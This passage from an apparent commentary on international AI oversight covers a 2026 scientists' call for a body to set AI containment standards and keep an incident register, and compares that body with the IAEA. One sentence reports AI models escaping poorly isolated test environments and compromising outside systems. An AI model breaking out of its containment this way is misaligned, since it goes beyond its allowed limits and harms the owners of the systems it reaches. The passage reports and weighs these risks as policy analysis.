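The evidence of danger has grown since Afina and Lewis wrote. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Report's account mentions recent cases in which models got out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. These incidents show a security risk, but not yet the kind of catastrophe Afina and Lewis had in mind.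 A few days before the scientists' call, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

The scientists propose a body that would set standards for containing AI systems and keep a register of serious incidents, a more modest role than that of an IAEA with inspectors counting chips. States might accept this more readily because it would reveal less about their research. The body could also gain powers later, as the IAEA did. But the IAEA was 13 years old when the NPT came into force and 40 when its board approved the Additional Protocol, while a fixed limit on compute could lose most of its value within three years.
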